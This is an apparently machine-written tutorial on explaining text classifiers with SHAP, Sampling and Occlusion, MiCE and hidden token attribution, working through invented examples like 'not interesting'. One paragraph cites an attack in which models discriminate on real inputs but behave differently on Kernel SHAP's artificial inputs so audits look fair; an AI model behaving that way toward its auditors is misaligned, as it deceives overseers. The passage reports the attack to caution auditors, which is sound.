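# Explaining text classifiers with MiCE, SOC, SHAP and hidden token attribution

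## Text classifiers and the questions an explanation can answer

A text classifier gives a piece of text a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, or "misogynous" and "not misogynous" for tweets. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks with a hundred million or more learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a particular prediction by inspecting those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained classifier without altering it.

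SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP) and Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) assign numbers to words. Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE) edits the text until the classifier's label changes. Hidden token attribution (HTA) measures how input words mix into the vectors inside the network. Interpreting any of these outputs requires knowing how the classifier turns a text into a score.

### From a text to label scores

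The papers that introduced SOC, MiCE and HTA all include experiments on BERT or a close variant of it. BERT is a transformer from Google, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe how it works.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It splits a rare word into several pieces, so a method that scores tokens can give one word two or three different scores. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) kept these scores separate, because averaging them would mean assuming that the model treats the pieces as a unit. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token (CLS), which doesn't represent any word, before the first token.

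Each token then becomes a vector, its embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to (a classifier of single texts has only one segment). In the smaller of the two BERT models, an embedding has 768 numbers.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position. Within a layer, a mechanism called self-attention builds each new vector partly from the vectors at the other positions, to the left and to the right, using weights it computes from the text. After a few layers, the hidden state at the position of "interesting" therefore also carries information about the rest of the sentence.

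At the top the classifier uses only one of these vectors, the last hidden state of the CLS token. Call it $C$. With $K$ labels, the classifier has a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per label, and it computes

$$s = C\,W^{\top}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

BERT learns general language skills from unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts all its weights on labelled examples and adds only $W$, which has 1,536 weights for a two-label task on the smaller model.

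The number $s_k$ is the logit of label $k$, and $p_k$ is its probability. A logit can be any real number. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the same change in a logit gap moves them less when they are near either end. Suppose one of two labels leads by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.98. Removing one word cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Removing another cuts the lead to 0 and the probability to 0.50. Each removal reduced the lead by 2, but the first lowered the probability by 0.10 and the second by 0.38.

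An explanation method has to use either logits or probabilities. Interpreto, a software library for explaining transformers, uses logits by default. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreto* that converting logits to probabilities couples the labels, so one label's probability can change because another label's logit changed. Attanasio and colleagues report changes in probability, while the SOC formula uses logits. The raw sizes of scores are therefore not directly comparable across such studies.

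### Removing a word, or nudging it

The simplest way to find out whether a word matters is to take it out and run the classifier again. This is occlusion. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, the paper that introduced SOC, define the occlusion score of a word or phrase $w$ in a text $x$ as

$$\phi(w, x) = s(x) - s(x_{-w};\, 0_w),$$

where $s$ is the score of the label in question and $0_w$ stands for padding tokens in the place of $w$. A positive score means that the word supported the label.

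Attanasio and colleagues describe a fine-tuned BERT classifier that wrongly labelled the sentence "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.476. Removing "smart" raised it by 0.008 and removing "are" by 0.011, while removing either of the other two words made almost no difference. On the probability scale, "woman" therefore has an occlusion score of 0.476 and "smart" has one of −0.008. The calculation takes six runs of the classifier, one on the full sentence and one with each word removed.

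Occlusion has two weaknesses that the later methods are meant to fix. The first is that removing a word leaves an off-distribution input, a text unlike those in the training data, so the score reflects the effect of that unusual input as well as the effect of the missing word. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token does not solve this, because although the token is common in BERT's first phase of training, Devlin and colleagues note that it never appears during fine-tuning, when the classifier learns its labels.

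The other weakness is that the score applies to the word only in its current context. Removing "interesting" from "not interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion marks "interesting" as a negative word.

Gradient attribution leaves the word where it is and asks how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in its embedding. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, who built HTA on this idea, start from the linear approximation of a network $f$ around the input embeddings $X$:

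$$f(X + \Delta X) \approx f(X) + \nabla_X f(X)^{\top} \Delta X, \qquad \mathrm{attr}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ contains one derivative for each number in the embedding of token $i$, which makes 768 in the smaller BERT. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) combines them into a single attribution. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) take the gradient of a label's logit and use the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) to decide which words to mask. Neither norm can be negative, so the attribution shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers the label's score. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding restores the sign, and Interpreto does this by default.

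One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every token, so the method takes little compute on long texts. Poché and colleagues describe gradients as the limit of ever smaller perturbations, which puts occlusion and gradient attribution in the same family. Their results can still differ greatly. With two labels, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 98% sure. In a confident prediction, every word can therefore have a tiny gradient, even if deleting one of them would change the predicted label. The factor is the same for all words in a text, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but gradients still measure the effect of a small change to the input rather than the removal of a word.

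### Faithfulness and plausibility

Either measurement can be used to colour the words of a text by importance, but the result may convince people without accurately describing the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it matches their expectations.

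They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon get better at judging when to trust the classifier, although they learn nothing about how it works, so an explanation tool can be useful even if it is entirely unfaithful. The danger is clearer in their other example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but is false.

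The sentence "You are a smart woman" shows that an explanation's plausibility depends on what the person judging it expects. Someone who knows only what "misogynous" means would expect no word in the sentence to support that label. Attanasio and colleagues, who relied on their own expectations, count an explanation that points to "woman" as plausible because earlier research had found that hate speech classifiers react to identity terms.

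Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanations, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out using people's labels of the correct answers, since a method must explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

An explanation can still be tested against the model's behaviour, but every such test assumes something. Tests of word scores usually rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. If that holds, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the prediction most. Attanasio and colleagues tested SHAP and SOC on this basis. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, and it fails even for "not interesting",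 where the two words do not contribute independently.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means there will always be some input where the two disagree. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which task, and on which kinds of input.

### Four different questions

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), measures how much each feature (here, each word) contributed to the difference between a single output and a baseline. The baseline is the output one would expect without knowing any of the input. The scores can be positive or negative, and adding them all to the baseline gives the output.

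SOC is more about the word or phrase than the particular sentence it appears in. It repeats the occlusion measurement with different neighbouring words, generated by a language model, and averages the results. Jin and colleagues accept that this makes it close to an explanation of the classifier's general behaviour, although they use it to explain individual predictions.

Ross and colleagues designed MiCE to answer contrastive questions, such as why a classifier assigned a text one label rather than another. MiCE answers with the closest text its search can find that receives the other label. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) is a survey that sorts methods by what they communicate, so it puts SHAP under "input features" and MiCE under "counterfactuals".

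HTA measures the share of a single hidden state that each input token contributed, without reference to any label. Accordingly, Attanasio and colleagues scored words with SHAP and SOC and used HTA only to examine hidden representations.

For the misclassified sentence, SHAP would split the "misogynous" score among the five words. SOC would estimate how much "woman" raises that score when the words around it vary, and MiCE would search for a similar sentence that the classifier labels harmless. HTA could measure how much "woman" contributes to the vector at the position of "smart" after the tenth layer, but even a large contribution would not show whether that vector raises or lowers the score.

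### What each method needs

The methods also differ in how much of the classifier, and how much besides the classifier, they require.

| Method | Label scores | Gradients | Hidden states | Auxiliary language model | Training data | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes | Only some versions | Only some versions | No | Sometimes, to stand in for missing words | A signed score per word; the scores and a baseline add up to the output |
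| SOC | Yes | No | No | Yes, to vary the neighbouring words | Yes, to train the language model | Signed scores for words and phrases, arranged in a hierarchy |
| MiCE | Yes | Yes, as published | No | Yes, to write the edits | Yes, with true labels or the classifier's own | An edited text with a different label |
| HTA | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Non-negative shares that sum to 1 for each hidden state |

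A method is model-agnostic in the strict sense if it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. This is true of Kernel SHAP but not of every version of SHAP. Deep SHAP works backwards through the components of the network, so Lundberg and Lee class it as specific to one type of model.

Jin and colleagues call SOC model-agnostic, which is true with respect to the classifier. But they trained its language model on the classifier's training data, so an outsider who can only send queries must find similar texts elsewhere. Kernel SHAP and SOC also need the label scores, and a service that returns only the winning label gives them very little information.

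Brunner and colleagues present hidden token attribution (HTA) as a general tool for models that use self-attention, but only someone who has the model's weights can run it.

Whether MiCE is model-agnostic depends on how strictly the term is defined. Ross and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" at the end of their paper, but their account of the experiments limits it to "any differentiable" classifier. Madsen and colleagues help to explain the looser usage. Their survey does not count differentiability as a constraint, because neural language models are usually differentiable. MiCE is model-agnostic in this looser sense because it does not depend on one architecture, but it does not meet the strict definition because both its stages use the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask.

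An experiment by Ross and colleagues partly shows how much the gradients matter. They used random masking in the first stage, where they train the model that writes the edits. On film reviews, MiCE still changed every prediction, but the average edit grew from 17% to 26% of the words. They did not change the second stage, the search for an edit, so the experiment does not show how well MiCE would do without gradients.

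## How SHAP divides a prediction among the words

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text classifier, the players are the words (or tokens) and the payoff is the score for one label. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The calculation requires $v(S)$ for every subset of the words, including the full text. The score with every word absent, $v(\varnothing)$, is the baseline.

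Suppose a film review classifier gives these invented scores to "not interesting" and its parts. A positive score means a favourable review.

| Words present | Score $v$ |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "interesting" | 0.6 |
| "not interesting" | −0.8 |

Occlusion gives "not" a score of −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4 and "interesting" a score of −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6. These add up to −2.0, although the text scores only 0.8 below the baseline. Separately, the words score −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.4, so combining them lowers the score by 1.2. The occlusion total is too low because it counts this 1.2 drop twice, once for each word.

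Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "interesting" then changes it by −0.6. If "interesting" comes first, it changes the score by 0.6, and "not" then changes it by −1.4. The averages are −0.8 for "not" and 0 for "interesting", which add up to the output. Each average is 0.6 lower than the word's effect on its own, because the method splits the −1.2 effect of combining the words equally between them.

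For a set $F$ of $M$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $M!$ possible orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

### The properties that single out Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee began with a broad class of explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up:

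$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fit this form. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores has all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the scores add up to the classifier's output for the full text.
- Missingness: a feature that was absent from the original input gets a score of 0.
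- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before to every subset, the word's score does not fall.

Occlusion fails local accuracy on "not interesting". Missingness makes little difference for text, since every word that needs a score is present.

Game theorists usually derive the same values from a different set of axioms, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets out. Two players who always contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry), a player who never changes the payoff gets 0 (dummy), and a player's scores in two separate games add up to its score in the combined game (additivity).

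Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. They told 52 people a story about three men who answered five, four and zero questions correctly and together earned $5 for the best score. The men's Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this story and in one about medical symptoms, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. The participants fully understood these games, so the result supports the Shapley rule as a way of sharing credit but is little evidence about explanations of a transformer.

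*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, emphasises that the uniqueness proof holds only once someone has fixed $v$. Two analysts can apply SHAP's formula exactly to the same classifier and sentence and get different scores because they disagree about what the classifier would have done without a given word.

### What it means for a word to be absent

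A classifier needs a text as input, so removing a word means either putting something in its place or closing the gap. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average output over all inputs that share the words in $S$. If $S$ contains only "not", $v(S)$ is the average score of texts that have "not" in that position, weighted by how common each text is. Nobody has enough data to estimate this average for every subset of the words in a long sentence.

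Kernel SHAP, the version that uses only the model's outputs, assumes that the features are independent. It replaces removed words with values from a background dataset without checking whether they fit the remaining words, so "not" could end up next to "Tuesday".

The SHAP library usually handles text more simply. According to its documentation, its text masker replaces removed tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if it has none. The masker can collapse a run of masked tokens into a single mask. It produces only one altered text for each subset of words, so it does no averaging. The baseline is the score of a text with every word masked, which may be far from the classifier's average output.

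Others delete the word, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) do in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* when they score parts of the input to a language model.

The choice of filler can change which words appear to matter. Suppose that filling the gap after "not" with typical words, such as "good" or "funny", gives an average score of −0.6 instead of the −0.2 that the mask token gave. If the other three scores stay the same, the Shapley value of "not" moves from −0.8 to −1.0 and that of "interesting" from 0 to 0.2. The two values still add up to −0.8, but "interesting" now appears to make the review more favourable, when before it appeared to have no effect.

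Background data can also introduce errors. Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022), in *GrammarSHAP*, found that the replacements sometimes included BERT's separator token, which changed the apparent length of the sentence, and the separator received a high score. They switched to mask tokens, which removed the problem and made their explainer 60 times faster because it no longer ran through the background texts. The switch also dropped the average that the original definition calls for.

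### Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by regression

The number of subsets doubles with each added word, so two words have four subsets and twenty have 1,048,576. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts a second would need about 17 minutes to score every subset of a 20-word sentence and 12 days for a 30-word one.

One way around this is to average the changes over a random sample of the orders. An older method, Shapley sampling values, does this separately for each feature. Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores together, so every run of the classifier helps determine every score.

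Its starting point was LIME, a method that removes random sets of words, runs the classifier on what is left and fits a linear model to the results. LIME gives more weight to some altered texts than to others, using a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP minimises

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

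The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full text, so the fitted model must match the classifier's output on both exactly. Software builds these two constraints into the regression instead of using infinite weights.

For "not interesting", only the two single-word texts remain to be fitted, each with a weight of ½. The scores must add up to −0.8, so the best fit is −0.8 for "not" and 0 for "interesting", the same as before. Local accuracy guarantees that the linear model matches the classifier on the full text, but not on parts of it. Here the linear model predicts −0.8 for "not" alone, where the classifier gave −0.2, and 0 for "interesting" alone, where the classifier gave 0.6.

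For a text of 20 words, SHAP gives a weight of 0.05 to each version that keeps or loses only one word, and about 0.000001 to each version that keeps ten. There are far more ten-word versions, but their weights add up to only 0.19, compared with 1 for the single-word versions. Versions that keep very few or nearly all of the words get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of one word.

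A budget of 2,000 runs covers about 0.2% of the subsets of a 20-word sentence. The scores therefore vary with the random draw, and two explanations of the same prediction can rank words with close scores differently. Lundberg and Lee measured this variation on two decision trees, one using all of its 10 features and the other only 3 of 100, with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy. Lundberg and Lee did not repeat the test on text. They used 50,000 samples for a classifier of handwritten digits, a number that would be expensive for anyone paying for each query. More runs reduce the sampling error, which an analyst can measure by repeating the calculation, but they don't correct a poor choice of mask.

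### Partition SHAP groups neighbouring tokens

Partition SHAP saves computation by skipping most subsets of tokens. It arranges the tokens in a tree, with the whole text at the top, and first divides the credit between the two largest blocks as if they were two words, which takes four scores. It then splits each block in two and divides that block's credit between its halves, considering the other block both present and absent. It repeats this down to single tokens.

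Each level of the tree doubles both the number of blocks and the number of contexts in which to score them. With a balanced tree, the number of runs therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 20 tokens need hundreds of runs instead of a million. The SHAP library's documentation calls the results Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. A contributor on GitHub has argued that they are really Winter values, which allow groups within groups. They can differ from ordinary Shapley values unless the model is linear, because a block's tokens have to enter the game together.

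A long text can still require too many runs, so users can set a limit. If Partition SHAP reaches the limit before it has split the text into single tokens, it assigns credit to whole blocks of tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation describes this as suitable for text, where a continuous passage makes sense as a unit. But every token in such a block receives the same score, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, so a row of identical scores may only mean that Partition SHAP reached its limit.

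The tree also determines which phrases can share credit. Partition SHAP's tree is binary, so it joins blocks in pairs even when the result is not a grammatical phrase. In GrammarSHAP, Mosca and colleagues took the groups from a parser, software that finds a sentence's grammatical structure, and ran a modified Kernel SHAP with each group as a single player. They compared three ways of scoring phrases on 20 texts, running DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) as the classifier on a laptop.

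| Method | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 2 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP, adding up the word scores in each phrase | 3,554 seconds |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 seconds |

Mosca and colleagues found that GrammarSHAP marked both praise and criticism in mixed reviews, while Kernel SHAP marked only passages that agreed with the overall verdict. They based this on reading a few examples and acknowledged that they had no quantitative test of quality. This is weak evidence that GrammarSHAP is worth a wait of three minutes instead of two seconds.

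The choice of unit affects SHAP's scores even without a parser. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. With words as the players, each gets ½. If the tokenizer splits the second word into two tokens, and the classifier recognises the word only when both are present, then with tokens as the players each of the three gets ⅓. The second word's total rises to ⅔, although the classifier has not changed.

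Kumar and colleagues identified a similar problem with features that duplicate each other. If the second word always appears with a companion that carries the same information, the conditional version of SHAP gives ⅔ to the first word and ⅙ to each of the pair. The companion cuts the second word's share from ½ to ⅙, and the pair together gets only ⅓. Anyone reporting SHAP scores has to decide what counts as a player, which the theorem does not specify.

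### Gradient versions need access to the model

GradSHAP, also called expected gradients, replaces the subsets with gradients. The documentation of an R package, innsight's *Expected Gradients*, gives the formula as

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim X',\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x - x') \times \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x}\right].$$

For text, $x$ stands for the embeddings of the words, because the method needs points between two inputs and there are none between words. The method picks a reference text $x'$ from the background data and a random point on the straight line between the two sets of embeddings. It takes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the embeddings and averages the results over many draws. A token's score is the sum of these averages over all the dimensions of its embedding. The version in Captum, a library for PyTorch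 models, also adds random noise to the input, according to Captum's *GradientShap* page.

Confident predictions have tiny gradients. Averaging along the line helps because the gradients may be larger at points nearer the reference text, where the prediction is still uncertain. According to the SHAP documentation, with enough draws the scores add up to the difference between the output and its expected value.

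The result only approximates the Shapley values. According to Captum, the method assumes that features are independent and that the explanation is a sum of their effects. The points along the line also don't correspond to actual texts. The main limitation is that the method needs a differentiable model whose gradients the user can compute. Someone who can only send texts to a classifier and read its label scores can run Kernel SHAP or Partition SHAP but not GradSHAP or Deep SHAP.

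### The choice between realistic and independent replacements

Kumar and colleagues argue that there is no satisfactory way to fill the gaps. Suppose a film review classifier ignores the word "Oscar" but responds to "masterpiece", and the two often appear in the same reviews. Under the conditional definition, "Oscar" still gets credit, because knowing that a text contains it raises the text's expected score. Some researchers regard this as a paradox, while others welcome it because it can expose a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race.

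Independent replacements avoid the problem because swapping a word that the classifier doesn't use never changes the output. But they also produce many off-distribution inputs, and the classifier's outputs on these inputs determine the scores for an ordinary sentence.

Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and others (2020) that exploits this weakness. The attackers built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but an auditor who relies on Kernel SHAP would need another check against a developer with a motive to deceive.

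Keeping dependent words together may be part of the answer. According to the SHAP documentation, if the tree puts closely related features in one group, the group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when they are separated. The division of that credit among the individual words still can. A language model could also fill the gaps with words that fit, as SOC does for the words around a phrase.

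Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, a problem that better replacements would not solve. They consider a model that multiplies its inputs, with independent features that average 0. Leaving out any feature makes the expected output 0, so the output changes only when the last feature is added, and every feature gets an equal share. For example, with inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. They conclude that Shapley values suit models that add effects but reveal little about models that multiply them.

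Lundberg and Lee's theorem uses consistency instead of additivity, but it leads to the same values and therefore the same equal split. Whether that split is wrong depends on the question. Both inputs are needed for the output, which is a reason to credit them equally, but the equal split doesn't show which input is unusually large.

### Whether a score of 0 means that a word is irrelevant

A harsher criticism comes from researchers who use formal logic to explain models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a model with two features, each either 0 or 1:

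| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row, where feature 1 is 1. The output stays at 1 unless feature 1 changes, whatever the value of feature 2. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0 and feature 2 has a score of 0.25.

The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Learning that feature 1 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if feature 2 is already known, so the two changes cancel out. Feature 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second. These results are not caused by arithmetic mistakes, sampling error or unrealistic inputs.

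One defence of SHAP is that it and the logical test measure different things. SHAP divides the gap between the output and the average output, while the logical test identifies features that guarantee the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of criticism, anticipates and rejects this defence. It argues that if a feature that matters most to a prediction can score 0, the scores will mislead people however they are interpreted. It adds that early advocates of Shapley values had promised that a feature without influence would get 0.

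That guarantee holds for a feature that never changes $v$. Feature 2 does change $v$, because it affects the output whenever feature 1 is 0. So the argument is partly about whether "influence" refers to this input or to all the inputs that went into the average. Either way, a SHAP score of 0 does not mean that a word can be removed without changing the output. In "not interesting", "interesting" scores 0, but removing it would raise the model's output for the review from −0.8 to −0.2.

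A positive score also doesn't show which change to a feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the expected output is 0, so the single feature gets a score of 2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ would reduce it, though a person might take the positive score to mean that increasing $x$ would raise the output.

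The logicians would keep the Shapley formula and change $v$, as Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé propose in *The Explanation Game* (2025). Létoffé and colleagues trace the fault to the use of expected outputs. Their replacement draws on the logical definition of an explanation. In a simple version, $v(S)$ would be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 if they do not. Feature 1 would then score 1 and feature 2 would score 0. Other critics have turned to measures of voting power from political science, according to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025).

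It is less clear how this helps someone with a text classifier. BERT has 30,000 tokens, so filling just two gaps gives 900 million possible replacements to check one by one. Marques-Silva and colleagues do outline an efficient way to estimate their scores and report preliminary experiments. Their small examples prove that SHAP can rank features misleadingly, but they don't show how often this happens on real sentences.

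### Long inputs and language models

Researchers have recently adapted Shapley values to language models that answer questions from long documents, to find the passages that led to an answer. This is difficult because a long document has too many subsets of words to score, and because Shapley values divide up a number but the model's answer is text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues convert the answer into a number first. If the model reveals its probabilities, they use the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer $y$, given an altered document $x$:

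$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

If the answer is a single class label, this value is the log probability of that label, as in ordinary classification. For models that return only text, the value is the similarity between the new answer and the original.

They handle long texts by scoring large units such as paragraphs first, then dividing only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and words. Their framework accepts several scoring algorithms, including one based on SHAP and one based on LIME. The LIME version uses about 5 to 10 runs per unit and removes only a few units at a time. Kernel SHAP, by contrast, gives a text with one unit left as much weight as a text with one unit missing, although the nearly empty text is much less like anything a user would submit.

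In automated and human evaluations on summarising and question answering, the framework gave more faithful explanations than the alternatives tested, including the models' own explanations of their answers. The framework does not depend on Shapley values, so these results support working from large units to small ones more than they support SHAP's way of dividing credit.

*TracLLM* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for a similar search through groups of passages. It assumes that a few key passages are responsible for an answer, and that either any one of them or all of them together are enough to produce it. Adding a group that contains a key passage then changes the result in at least one order of adding the groups, so its Shapley value is above 0. Adding a group without one never changes the result, so its value is 0. There cannot be more groups with a key passage than there are key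 passages, so a search that keeps at least that many of the highest-scoring groups at each step keeps every key passage. The proof does not cover passages that overlap, contradict one another or contribute only a little, as real passages can.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model, which makes predictions from the most similar stored examples. Shapley values for such a model can be calculated exactly in a reasonable time. The paper reports that this method improves the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11–23% on two benchmarks. The Shapley values describe the nearest-neighbour model, so they explain the language model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

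## How Sampling and Occlusion scores words and phrases

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) scores words and phrases separately. In "not interesting", it estimates the effect of "interesting" when the words around it vary, separately estimates the effect of the whole phrase, and shows both scores. A large gap between the phrase's score and the total of its words' scores means that the combination matters. SHAP has to divide the effect of the combination between the two words, which is why it gives "interesting" a score of 0 in this phrase.

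### Two requirements for a phrase score

Jin and colleagues designed SOC around two properties. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means that a phrase should get the same score whatever sentence it appears in. They need context independence to measure the surplus from joining two phrases:

$$\text{surplus} = \phi(p_1 p_2) - \phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2).$$

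In the invented film review, the surplus of −1.2 is the effect of combining "not" and "interesting". The same subtraction with the words' occlusion scores gives +1.2, because those scores count that effect twice. This would wrongly suggest that combining the words makes the review more favourable.

An earlier method, contextual decomposition, also tried to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself. It splits every hidden state into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ that involves the other words, and it carries both parts up through the network. The $\beta$ part of the last hidden state gives the phrase's score. The trouble comes wherever the network applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum of the two parts. Leaving out bias terms, the method updates the phrase's part to

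$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\bigr].$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone, and that $\beta$ is 1. Then $\beta'$ is 1 when $\gamma$ is 0, but ½ when $\gamma$ is −2. The phrase's contribution changes with the rest of the sentence, so the method is not context-independent. A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), removes $\gamma$ from this step but still uses it to divide up the bias terms.

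Jin and colleagues fixed the method by averaging over many possible contexts at each nonlinear step, and called the result Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD). SCD still requires access to the network's internals. SOC applies the same averaging to the classifier's output, which makes it much easier to implement.

### From sampled neighbours to a score

SOC estimates what Jin and colleagues call the N-context independent importance of a phrase $p$ in a text $x$:

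$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\bigr].$$

Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ words next to the phrase, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements for those words, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is missing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Mask the $N$ neighbouring words and have a language model fill them in, given the phrase and the rest of the text. Do this $K$ times.
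2. Run the classifier on each of the $K$ new texts.
3. Put padding tokens in place of the phrase in each new text and run the classifier again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first for each text, and average the $K$ differences.

Suppose the phrase is the single word "interesting", only the word before it varies, and the language model supplies four options for that word. The scores are again invented, and the last row matches the earlier example.

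| Sampled neighbour | Score with "interesting" | Score with padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "quite" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "really" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "not" | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The SOC score is the average difference, 0.35. Plain occlusion on "not interesting" uses only the last row and gives −0.6.

The result depends on how often the language model samples "not" before "interesting". If the four draws had been "very", "quite", "not" and "not", the score would have been about 0.03. The differences in the table vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 0.32. With 20 draws and the same spread, the standard error would still be about 0.14.

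The contexts could come from the training data, but a long phrase may never occur there. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a bidirectional language model on the training texts to generate plausible neighbouring words for phrases missing from the training data. Only words within the window vary, so the rest of the sentence can still affect the score. SOC therefore achieves context independence only approximately unless the window covers the whole text.

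To build the hierarchy, SOC repeats the calculation for longer phrases. If a parse of the sentence is available, its branches determine which phrases to score. Otherwise, a clustering algorithm starts with single words and uses the scores to choose which neighbouring pieces to join. In one negative film review, the resulting diagram marked "a breath of fresh air" as positive. In a task about relationships between people, SCD with clustering identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings, which contextual decomposition missed.

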